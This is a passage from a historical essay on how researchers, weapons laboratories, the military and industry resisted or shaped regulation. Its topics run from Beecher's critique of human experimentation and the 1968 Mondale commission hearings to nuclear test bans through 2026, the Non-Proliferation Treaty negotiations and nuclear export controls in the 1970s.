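Beecher named none of the researchers. According to the historian David Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside*, a colleague at Harvard Law School had warned him that naming them might expose them to lawsuits or prosecution. Rothman, whom Proto (2011) quotes, thought Beecher's most important conclusion was that such practices "represented the mainstream of science". An outsider would have found it harder to convince people of that. Beecher's paper came four months after the Public Health Service's policy, so it cannot have caused the policy. The profession also remained divided after the paper appeared. When the Willowbrook study was attacked again in 1971, the editors of the two leading American medical journals defended the study.

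In 1959 Beecher had written that most rules for experiments on people would probably do more harm than good. In 1961, when the Army wanted to apply consent rules based on the Nuremberg Code to the research it paid for at universities, he objected. He had a personal stake, since he had military contacts and had done research with LSD in the 1950s. However, Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* reports that human experimentation was already troubling him in 1952.

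Beecher's main argument, and a good one, was that it is naive to assume consent is easy to get, because patients often cannot grasp the risks and will agree to almost anything their doctor suggests. A signed consent form may therefore prove very little. He concluded that subjects had to depend mostly on a conscientious investigator, but his 22 examples are strong evidence that this protection was not enough. If patients cannot protect themselves by refusing, that is a reason for someone other than the investigator to review the experiment first.

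### The scientists against Mondale's commission

Surgeons in South Africa performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967. Two months later Senator Walter Mondale, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed a National Commission on Health Science and Society to spend a year studying the legal, social and ethical implications of medical research. The U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Health Science and Society* (1968) records seven days of hearings on the proposal between 7 March and 2 April.

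The most careful criticism came from Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford. Lederberg (1968), in *Hearings on the human impact of advance in biological science*, complained that the resolution combined a review of how efficiently the government ran health research with an inquiry into ethics, two unrelated jobs that called for different people. He preferred a rival bill to study only artificial organs and transplants. He also warned that the state could use the "protection" of individuals as cover for intruding on their freedom, and ended by appealing for research money.

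Some people took this as a claim that experts should decide for everyone, which Lederberg returned on 28 March to deny. He said he feared that guidelines written after one year of study would lock in the values of the moment. If such a commission had written rules on birth control or abortion ten or twenty years earlier, it might have held back a change in public opinion that was still under way. He wanted the commission to frame questions and leave the answers to longer debate. On experiments with patients, he thought it should check whether the bodies already working on the problem were asking the right questions.

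Christiaan Barnard, who had led the South African transplant team, told the senators more bluntly that a commission would hold American surgeons back so far that they would never catch up with him. Owen Wangensteen, a prominent surgeon from Mondale's state, wanted to leave such decisions to the people who did the work. The biochemist Arthur Kornberg, another Nobel laureate from Stanford, described the medical promise of molecular biology and asked for much more federal funding, according to the National Library of Medicine's summary of Kornberg (1968), in *Hearings on the Human Impact of Advance in Biological Science*. Stewart, the Surgeon General, defended his review committees as a middle way between federal control of each experiment and leaving the decision to a single scientist.

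Lederberg was right about the mandate, because one year was too short for so many topics and hasty rules on transplants could have led to deaths. But Barnard's warning was far-fetched, since the resolution called only for a study and would not have stopped any operations. The case for leaving decisions to the people who did the work was weaker still, because it did not account for the Brooklyn injections or Beecher's 22 examples, most of which came from respected researchers. Kornberg's request for money was irrelevant to whether anyone should examine the ethics of the research it would fund.

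Mondale's resolution failed in 1968. The scientists' opposition probably contributed, but there was also no scandal with known victims behind the proposal, as there had been behind the drug law. Mondale tried again in later sessions, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on a similar commission in 1971. Congress created one in the research law of 1974, after the Tuskegee revelations, and gave it the narrower task of protecting research subjects.

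## Nuclear test bans since 1958

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the first treaty to restrict nuclear weapons tests, barred the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing in the air, under water and in space. In return for their support, President Kennedy promised the American armed forces and weapons laboratories vigorous underground testing and more money. This was a much larger concession than the Public Health Service made in 1966, when it won researchers over by letting their own colleagues review them.

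### What the laboratories and armed forces wanted

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. Designers needed tests to learn whether new weapons worked. Livermore, the newer of the two American design laboratories, wanted to develop small weapons for the battlefield and for defence. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission until mid-1958, and senior Pentagon officials believed that testing kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still thought so in April 1963, when they called for "an energetic test program in all environments".

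The physicist Hans Bethe, who led a White House study of a test ban in 1958, argued that the United States would stay ahead if both sides stopped testing. He told the acting Secretary of State that the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield". This was a good answer to the argument that the United States needed more tests to keep its superiority, but it gave the Livermore laboratory no reason to support a ban, because the laboratory's job was to design the weapons that Bethe thought the country could do without.

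In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and challenged the United States and Britain to do the same. In August, Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss that the Atomic Energy Commission's position offered no prospect except an endless arms race. He then offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did, and from early November none of the three tested for almost three years.

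### Telling explosions from earthquakes

The moratorium had no inspectors, and a permanent treaty seemed to need them. Aircraft can collect the radioactive debris from a test in the air, but an underground test may leave only a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to assess what instruments could detect. They concluded that about 170 stations on land could pick up explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some doubtful tremors.

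Within months the American government decided this was too optimistic. Air Force analysts studied underground tests from that autumn and reported that many more earthquakes than expected would look like explosions. The Soviet delegates correctly rejected the new figures. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that the mistake took several years to come out. Secrecy had similarly protected Groves's forecast of a long atomic monopoly.

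The number of earthquakes mattered because inspectors could visit only a sample of them. In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough for a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors. If five of those were secret tests, inspectors who picked 20 sites at random would have had about a two in three chance of visiting at least one. With three inspections, the most the Soviet Union ever offered, the chance would have been one in seven. But if there were only 50 unidentified tremors, ten inspections would have worked as well as 20 among 100. Intelligence about where to look would have improved the odds.

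Edward Teller, the physicist who directed Livermore, raised another difficulty. A government could use a technique called "decoupling", which meant exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity so that the blast pushed less hard on the rock and produced a weaker tremor. Carson Mark of Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory, doubted that it would work. Teller was right about the physics, as American scientists showed in 1966 when they set off a small device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. But a government would also have to dig a big enough cavity in secret, and Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told colleagues in 1959 that moved earth was fairly easy to spot.

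No monitoring system could detect every small test, so the dispute was partly about how much certainty a treaty needed. Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", according to one of his officials, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on a system without gaps. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreement. Late in 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, indicated that he could accept two or three inspections a year. The United States lowered its minimum to seven, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

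### Fallout in milk and wheat

Few voters followed the argument about earthquakes, but fallout affected all of them. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific exploded with a force of 15 megatons, almost twice what its designers expected. It contaminated some 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat fell ill, and one of them died. The AEC denied that its tests were harming anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body takes up like calcium. It falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's bones and teeth. By 1959 researchers had found it in American milk and wheat.

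By Olson's logic, people exposed to fallout should have stayed unorganised, since each ran only a tiny risk. A 2001 federal study cited by Burr and Montford tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, about one for every 16,000 people then alive. Nobody could identify which deaths fallout had caused, but parents gave their children milk every day, and scientists could measure the fallout in it.

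In 1958 scientists and residents in St Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to test for strontium-90. Families sent in tens of thousands, and each child got a badge as a small incentive to take part. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded the year before, bought newspaper advertisements against testing. On 1 November 1961, two months after the Soviet Union resumed tests, a new group called Women Strike for Peace brought out perhaps 50,000 women to demonstrate in about 60 cities. Senators noticed these campaigns. In the debate on the 1963 treaty, which the CIA's *NUCLEAR TEST BAN TREATY* (1963) reproduces, Vance Hartke of Indiana said that every mother who worried about her babies' health was looking to the Senate. He expected the Soviet Union to break the treaty, but thought even a month without new fallout would be worth having.

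### The price of the 1963 treaty

The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests it had long been preparing. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003). That October the Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a strong reason to ease tensions.

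When American and British negotiators arrived in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection, but he would now accept a ban that exempted underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The negotiators finished in ten days. The idea of exempting underground tests had come from people who wanted to keep testing. Teller had asked in 1958 for a treaty that let small underground tests continue, and John McCone, who succeeded Strauss at the AEC, proposed in January 1959 to ban only atmospheric tests until the dispute over detection was settled.

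The treaty still needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Teller now opposed it, telling senators that without atmospheric tests the United States could not perfect a defence against missiles. Strauss called the treaty "a clay pigeon" that the Soviet Union would break when it suited Moscow. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, doubted that the country could keep its superiority under the treaty. The Joint Chiefs found that the treaty had military disadvantages but judged them acceptable, though General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said he would probably have opposed it if the negotiators had not already initialled it.

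The Chiefs' support was conditional. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, named four test-ban safeguards, which Time magazine reported from the hearings:

1. a "comprehensive and aggressive" programme of underground tests;
2. modern weapons laboratories, with enough work to keep nuclear technology advancing;
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
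4. better means of detecting secret atmospheric tests.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat influential on defence, made the Joint Chiefs of Staff put their requirements in writing. Kennedy confirmed the commitments in a letter to the Senate, which approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It would have failed if 15 supporters had changed sides. Burr and Montford judge that opposition from the Chiefs would have doomed it.

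The third and fourth safeguards were reasonable precautions after the Soviet Union unexpectedly resumed testing in 1961. The first two were concessions to win the support of the laboratories and the armed forces, letting them keep most of what a test ban would have taken from them. The laboratories may not have needed so much protection. Senator William Fulbright, who managed the treaty in the Senate, pointed out that their staffs had grown even during the moratorium.

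The two main predictions of the treaty's opponents did not come true. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere again, although some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders. The United States also built a missile defence with nuclear warheads, which it tested underground. It shut the system down in 1976, within months of making it fully operational, largely because a big Soviet attack could have overwhelmed it.

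### Less fallout and more tests

The three original parties conducted about 450 atmospheric tests before the treaty and none after it. France and China refused to sign and held about 70 more between them, the last in 1980. A UN scientific committee estimates that the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963, at about 5 per cent of the natural background, and has since fallen by about 95 per cent. The treaty is probably the main reason for the fall, because both superpowers had been testing in the air at a record pace the year before it was signed.

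The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not slow the development of weapons. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 46 a year, all underground, from 1964 to 1969. Roughly three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 were underground.

A full ban failed in 1963 for reasons on both sides. Khrushchev feared spies, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. In Washington, a treaty banning underground tests would have had to pass the Senate without meeting the Joint Chiefs' main condition, that those tests continue. Closing the seemingly small gap between three inspections and five or six would probably not have produced a treaty. Kennedy could realistically choose only between a limited ban and no ban.

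The limited ban made a full ban harder to get. Kimball and Boese observe that it removed the most visible part of the arms race and much of the public pressure. Parents no longer had to worry about new fallout in milk, but the laboratories still had as much at stake as before. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts how even that treaty stalled in the Senate amid arguments about Soviet cheating. It did not take effect until 1990.

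### Stockpile stewardship and the 1996 ban

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and declared a moratorium the next year. In 1992 Congress imposed a pause on American tests and allowed only a few more before a permanent end in 1996. By then the laboratories had a new argument for testing, which was that plutonium and explosives change as they age, and without tests the country might not learn that its weapons had stopped working. This was a real technical problem, though raising it may also have helped the laboratories' budgets.

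President Clinton responded with the stockpile stewardship programme, which pays the laboratories to maintain weapons without nuclear explosions. Laboratory staff take sample warheads apart, simulate explosions on supercomputers and study fusion with a giant laser at Livermore. In "subcritical" experiments, they compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. By the late 1990s the programme cost about $4.5 billion a year. Clinton also attached conditions to a comprehensive ban. They closely followed the Joint Chiefs' 1963 list but replaced underground tests with stewardship. He added that the United States could leave the treaty if it could no longer certify that an essential weapon was safe and reliable.

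After negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the required consensus, supporters took the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote in September 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international physicians' group opposed to nuclear weapons. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that Republican opponents argued the treaty would hamper modernisation of the arsenal and that other countries could cheat undetected. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, as they had in 1963. But this time the concession offered to win support was a substitute for testing, and the laboratory directors could not yet promise senators that it would work.

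The United States has held no explosive nuclear test since September 1992. Congress ordered the halt before the stockpile stewardship program began, and the end of the Cold War had reduced the demand for new designs. The program therefore did not cause the halt, but it has probably helped it last. The laboratories have been able to vouch for the weapons each year without a test, and they now have a large budget that does not depend on explosions.

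### The moratorium in 2026

By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it. It still has not entered into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. Eight of them never have: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Only North Korea has tested since, most recently in 2017.

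In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear because, as Lewis and Stein pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), that department does not test warheads. The Energy Secretary, whose department does test them, soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions. Eleven months later, the Council on Foreign Relations found that none had taken place. Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in November 2026 that Moscow was keeping to its moratorium but would respond to American tests, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

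Washington also accuses China of a very small secret test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. Monitoring data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). China is suspected of decoupling the explosion, the trick Teller described in 1958. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that runs the American weapons programme, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the blast imitated a decoupled nuclear test.

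On-site inspections might settle such a case, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising an inspection in Namibia, the head of the test-ban organisation told Kommersant in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The senators who rejected the treaty in 1999 because cheating might go undetected helped to prevent such inspections, although American ratification alone would not have been enough to allow them.

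Bethe's 1958 argument also still applies. Experts whom Losey consulted for *Experts* (2025) expect that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up with American knowledge. Meanwhile, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China raised the idea first.

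## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear exporters, 1967 to 1978

The 1963 test ban did not stop China from testing its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. The next year, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They most needed the signatures of industrial countries that could have built a bomb but had not, above all West Germany. These countries had nuclear industries to protect, and West Germany fought the treaty's inspection rules and then, in the mid-1970s, limits on what its companies could sell.

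### The treaty's terms

At first the superpowers disagreed mainly about an American plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, which Moscow believed would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. They settled the matter in secret talks late in 1966, according to *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* by Goldschmidt, a French atomic official who later chaired the board of the IAEA. Washington gave up the plan, and Moscow accepted the American nuclear weapons already stationed in allied countries.

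The final text opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It counts as a nuclear-weapon state any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The main obligations are these:

| Article | What it requires | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them | The Soviet Union, to rule out the NATO fleet |
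| II | All other members may not acquire or make nuclear explosives | Both superpowers |
| III | These other members must accept IAEA inspections, and no member may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to them or to non-members without inspections | Both superpowers |
| IV | All members keep an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear technology and must help to spread it | West Germany, Japan, Italy and developing countries |
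| VI | All members must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race | States without nuclear weapons |

Articles IV and VI were concessions to the countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI required little of the nuclear powers, since it set no deadline and did not oblige them to scrap any weapons. Article IV was far more valuable to the non-nuclear countries. Goldschmidt sums up the treaty as banning nuclear explosions and allowing everything else, including enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Lilienthal's consultants had wanted an international monopoly on both.

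India and Brazil did not sign the treaty. They correctly objected that it was unequal, and they wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. The superpowers replied, also correctly, that a device for digging a canal could destroy a city. They offered to carry out such explosions for other members at low cost, but never did.

### West German objections

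By February 1967 the American embassy in Bonn was describing the West German debate over the treaty as "raging". *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes 1967), a secret memorandum of 1 March from the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported who was objecting and why.

Many critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty feared that West Germany would fall behind in civil nuclear technology and miss the useful by-products of weapons research. They included Fritz Berg, the president of the Federation of German Industry, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Foreign Minister Willy Brandt and the Social Democrats' parliamentary leader, Helmut Schmidt, shared this fear, although they supported the treaty in principle. Two conservative members of parliament, Erik Blumenfeld and the Bavarian Guttenberg, and various scientists feared that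 IAEA inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets. Another conservative expected the Soviet Union to hold back German industry by claiming that civil projects were secret weapons work.

The argument about by-products was weak. Karl Wirtz, a German reactor expert, told ministers that civil research would not suffer without the by-products, and most of those present were reportedly relieved. The fear of espionage was more reasonable, because an inspector has to see at least part of a plant and its operators may have secrets worth stealing. American officials answered that a government could refuse any particular inspector.

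Hughes judged the strongest motives for the opposition to be "psychological, political, and military", rather than these objections. Many West Germans suspected the superpowers of making a deal behind their backs and did not want to rank below Britain and France permanently. Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauss, who led the Bavarian conservatives, wanted to keep open the option of a European nuclear force. The embassy suspected that some critics also wanted to keep open the option of a German bomb. Hughes agreed, though he noted that none of them was calling for a weapons programme at the time.

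The department wanted the treaty, so its judgement of the critics' motives deserves some caution. But the critics' behaviour supports that judgement, because they kept raising new objections after Washington had answered the old ones. On 8 April, Hughes (1967) went further in *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, suspecting Bonn of trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame. German diplomats were asking for wording that Moscow would probably reject and encouraging Italy, India and Japan to complain. They also wanted every NATO ally to have a veto over when the draft went to the negotiating conference. Hughes admitted that he had no direct evidence of a decision to wreck the treaty, and that some of the technical complaints were "partially legitimate".

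### What Washington changed

The Americans could address the commercial complaints by limiting what inspectors saw, whereas making West Germany the equal of Britain would have meant giving up the treaty's purpose.

An early American draft had required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a State Department briefing paper (Malin 1967), reports that by 21 April Washington had rewritten much of the text, mostly in response to German requests. Inspections would now apply to nuclear material rather than all nuclear activities, and they had to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. The preamble supported research on checking the flow of material with instruments at "certain strategic points", which would give inspectors less reason to walk around a plant. The right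 to civil technology moved from the preamble into the binding part of the treaty.

The hardest dispute was over who would inspect. West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already had a joint inspectorate under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and wanted the IAEA to accept its work. The American draft of early April gave the two organisations three years to agree on how the IAEA would check Euratom's inspections. If they failed, the IAEA would inspect the plants itself. West Germany asked on 19 April to drop this automatic penalty, and the United States agreed the next day. The new wording called only for an agreement within three years.

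The Soviet Union still had to consent, and it disliked Euratom because it thought the Germans would in effect be inspecting themselves. The final treaty let countries negotiate their inspection agreements with the IAEA as a group. Euratom's inspectors kept their jobs, but the IAEA verified their work as it would any government's own records. That compromise was sensible. Limiting inspections to nuclear material probably did more harm, because an inspector who checks declared material at agreed points is unlikely to find an undeclared plant.

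Bonn also wanted the treaty to expire. Malin had heard that Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger needed a limit of perhaps 15 years to satisfy his party, and a limited duration was still among the German demands that October, according to *State Department Telegram 50379 to US Embassy Bonn, 'NPT'* (1967). The final text set a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty. The United States and Britain also offered to open their own civil plants to the IAEA, so that they would run the same risk of espionage. Goldschmidt thought the offer mostly symbolic, since both governments could exclude any plant on national security grounds and the Soviet Union refused to join in.

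None of this satisfied Strauss, who threatened to break up the governing coalition if it signed the treaty. Kiesinger put off the decision. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat who could not find one supporter of the treaty among the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials in Bonn. West Germany signed only on 28 November 1969, after an election made Brandt chancellor and put Strauss's party out of government.

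By then part of the nuclear industry had gone from opposing the treaty to supporting it. *From Bonn with love*, a history of West German nuclear exports, cites a 1969 industry magazine article that argued delay would hurt German companies "a great deal more" than signing. Countries outside the treaty might have trouble importing nuclear material and finding foreign partners. The companies had won what they needed in Article IV, and in March 1970, the month the treaty took effect, West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together in a consortium called Urenco. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975.

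### India's test and the sale to Brazil

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water supplied by the United States. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. The test gave new significance to Homi Bhabha's fight in 1956 to keep control of India's plutonium. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that the American controls had been "lousy".

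The test exposed a gap in the treaty. Article III required inspections of exported nuclear material and equipment, but it did not stop a member from selling the two most dangerous kinds of plant, enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to a country that had refused to sign. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. A country with either kind of plant could expel the inspectors and might then be close to building a bomb.

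Under an agreement that West Germany and Brazil signed on 27 June 1975, German companies would build up to eight power reactors in Brazil over 15 years, together with enrichment and reprocessing plants, and train Brazilians to run them. No developing country had bought all three types of plant before. Brazil had a military government and a rivalry with Argentina, which was ahead of it in nuclear technology.

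The sale was worth about 12 billion marks, or 800 million a year, and was the largest export order in West German history. The government expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs. The main contractor, Kraftwerk Union, belonged to the electrical companies Siemens and AEG and wanted to end General Electric and Westinghouse's dominance of the world market. It needed foreign orders because domestic demand made up only 40 per cent of the German nuclear industry's business, according to *Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich 2014), a study of German government files. West Germany would also get a share of any uranium found in Brazil. The enrichment plant was part of the deal's appeal for Brazil, which had first approached Westinghouse and turned to the Germans when Washington refused to let the company sell enrichment technology.

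The German government had a good legal case. The treaty allowed such exports under inspection, and the right to civil technology was the main reason Bonn had signed. Brazil accepted IAEA inspections of everything it bought. According to *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012), the inspections also covered other Brazilian plants that used German know-how. Schmidt, who had become chancellor in 1974, told American journalists that Brazil was taking on greater obligations than treaty members had.

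American officials and some German ones doubted that inspections could stop Brazil from copying the plants for a weapons programme. Hellmuth Roth, the disarmament specialist in the Foreign Office, wrote in a memorandum that it was a "self-delusion" to think the sale compatible with non-proliferation. The foreign minister suggested consultations, but they never took place, and the office shelved the memorandum as no longer urgent. The trade officials negotiating the sale wrote the recommendation that went to the cabinet.

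### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

No exporter wanted to give up such orders while its competitors kept selling. When an American official asked Bonn to delay the sale to Brazil, the chief German negotiator, Peter Hermes, responded with what is known as the foreign availability argument. He said that Germany might lose the order, perhaps to the Americans, without helping non-proliferation at all. His suspicion of the Americans was unfair, since Washington had stopped Westinghouse from selling Brazil the same technology. But France could have taken the order, and Kissinger feared that it would.

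The obvious remedy was for all the exporters to agree on the same limits. A committee of treaty members had already drawn up a "trigger list" of exports that required inspections, but it did not cover know-how, and France had refused to join the treaty. The West Germans and the Japanese were unlikely to accept limits without France. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger persuaded the French to take part. The French were also worried about the spread of the bomb but did not want to look like members of a cartel against poorer countries. Kissinger gave them the three assurances they asked for: the group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany,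 Canada and Japan first met in London in April 1975 and later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

In November they agreed on guidelines. A buyer had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, and had to protect the material from theft and accept IAEA inspections of anything on the trigger list, which now included know-how for enrichment and reprocessing. Suppliers promised "restraint" in selling such technology and agreed to consult one another about sensitive cases.

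The guidelines had no legal force, and they left out at least as much as they covered. After its experience with India, Canada wanted to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear plants to inspection. France refused because this amounted to imposing the treaty on countries that had rejected it. Kissinger had wanted the same rule as Canada, but he would not risk losing France over it. The United States proposed requiring suppliers to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold, but the guidelines only recommended this. The list of controlled exports also omitted dual-use equipment, such as the electrical inverters that Pakistan later tried to buy in Britain for its enrichment programme.

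The French condition exempted existing contracts, which protected the sales that had caused the alarm. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about the "role of crass business interests", which treated proliferation as insoluble and therefore kept selling. Still, the group put France and West Germany on record as favouring restraint and gave the United States a forum to press for more.

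### Which sales went ahead

South Korea was the first to give up its purchase. President Park Chung-hee had secretly decided in December 1974 to develop nuclear weapons, and his government was negotiating to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to stop helping with South Korea's civil reactors and, more seriously, to withdraw American troops. South Korea cancelled the order around the end of 1975, and France accepted the loss. Cleary thinks the threat worked because South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and because the United States had no competing interest in letting the sale proceed.

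The same method failed with Pakistan. Its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, wanted a French reprocessing plant although the country had only one power reactor. "What he wants is to build a bomb," a deputy told Kissinger. In 1976 the United States offered Pakistan 100 attack aircraft if it would drop the plan. But the United States had cut off arms sales during Pakistan's wars with India, and Bhutto did not trust American promises.

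So the pressure shifted to France. In December 1976 the French government announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, but exempted the one for Pakistan. By October 1977 it had decided to stop that sale too. France had less to lose than West Germany from ending these sales, since it could reprocess other countries' fuel in its own plants. French officials had realised that this service would earn more than selling plants that made customers self-sufficient. They were sincerely worried about proliferation, but a rule against new plants also suited France commercially. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead.

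West Germany had no such business to fall back on, and it refused to cancel the sale to Brazil. President Gerald Ford never raised the matter with Schmidt when they met in 1975. His successor, Jimmy Carter, had campaigned against the sale and sent his vice president to Bonn within days of taking office in January 1977. Schmidt responded with figures on the jobs German industry would lose. He also told the American secretary of state that he would lose face with parliament and industry if he gave in. Carter's public pressure had made giving in more embarrassing, because even Germans who agreed with him about proliferation resented the pressure. In April 1977, days before Carter was due to announce his new nuclear policy, Schmidt approved sending Brazil the blueprints.

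Two months later Bonn announced that it would stop licensing exports of reprocessing plants. The decision did not apply to existing contracts, so the sale to Brazil stood, but the government quietly dropped a similar plan for Iran. Some historians think French pressure mattered more than American pressure. At the London summit that May, the French president had told Schmidt that France did not want to become Germany's accomplice if reprocessing technology of French origin reached Brazil.

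Brazil got much less than it had ordered. Britain and the Netherlands, as partners in Urenco, had vetoed the export of its gas centrifuges, the enrichment technology that Brazil wanted most. The Germans instead supplied the jet nozzle, an experimental process that used a great deal of electricity and never became commercial. Brazil postponed the reprocessing plant indefinitely as costs rose and its demand for electricity fell short of forecasts. Forty-five years after the agreement, only one of the eight reactors was complete. Cost and poor technology limited the sale more than American diplomacy did, though the British and Dutch veto also constrained it.

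### Congress ties aid and trade to restraint

The US Congress was less patient with the exporters than Ford and Kissinger were. In 1976 it passed an amendment by Senator Stuart Symington that cut off American economic and military aid to countries that supplied or received enrichment or reprocessing technology. Countries could keep their aid if the buyer opened all its nuclear plants to IAEA inspection and, where possible, the new plant came under multinational management.

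Multinational management was then a popular idea, and the Ford administration had proposed it to Iran. In private Kissinger called it a "fraud", because the host country could expel its foreign partners and keep the plant. Under a 1977 amendment by Senator John Glenn, multinational management no longer saved countries that bought or sold reprocessing technology from losing aid. The amendment also cut off aid to any country without nuclear weapons that exploded a nuclear device. The president could waive the penalties under both amendments.

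These threats were more serious for Pakistan than for France or West Germany, which did not depend on American aid. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 used trade instead. It allowed American nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons only if they accepted inspections of all their nuclear plants, the rule that France had kept out of the suppliers' guidelines. It also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that foreign customers would need American consent to reprocess fuel from the United States. Customers that refused could lose their supply.

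The strongest opposition came from the allies who bought this fuel. Schmidt called the Act an "unfriendly act" and a "breach of law". He had a point, since the United States was changing the terms of contracts that its customers had relied on when they built their reactors. Officials in the Ford administration had also opposed such methods. Kissinger warned in 1976 that if the other suppliers rejected the strategy, Washington would have to choose between coercing its allies and abandoning its policy. His adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt thought cutting off the allies' fuel would be the "death knell for NATO".

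Both houses nevertheless passed the 1978 Act with very few votes against. Westinghouse and General Electric could lose reactor orders from countries that refused full inspections, but the US government had already kept American companies from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Much of the burden therefore fell on foreigners, who could not vote for members of Congress. Congress also gave the Euratom countries a two-year grace period on the new terms and let the president extend it, and Carter applied the law leniently.

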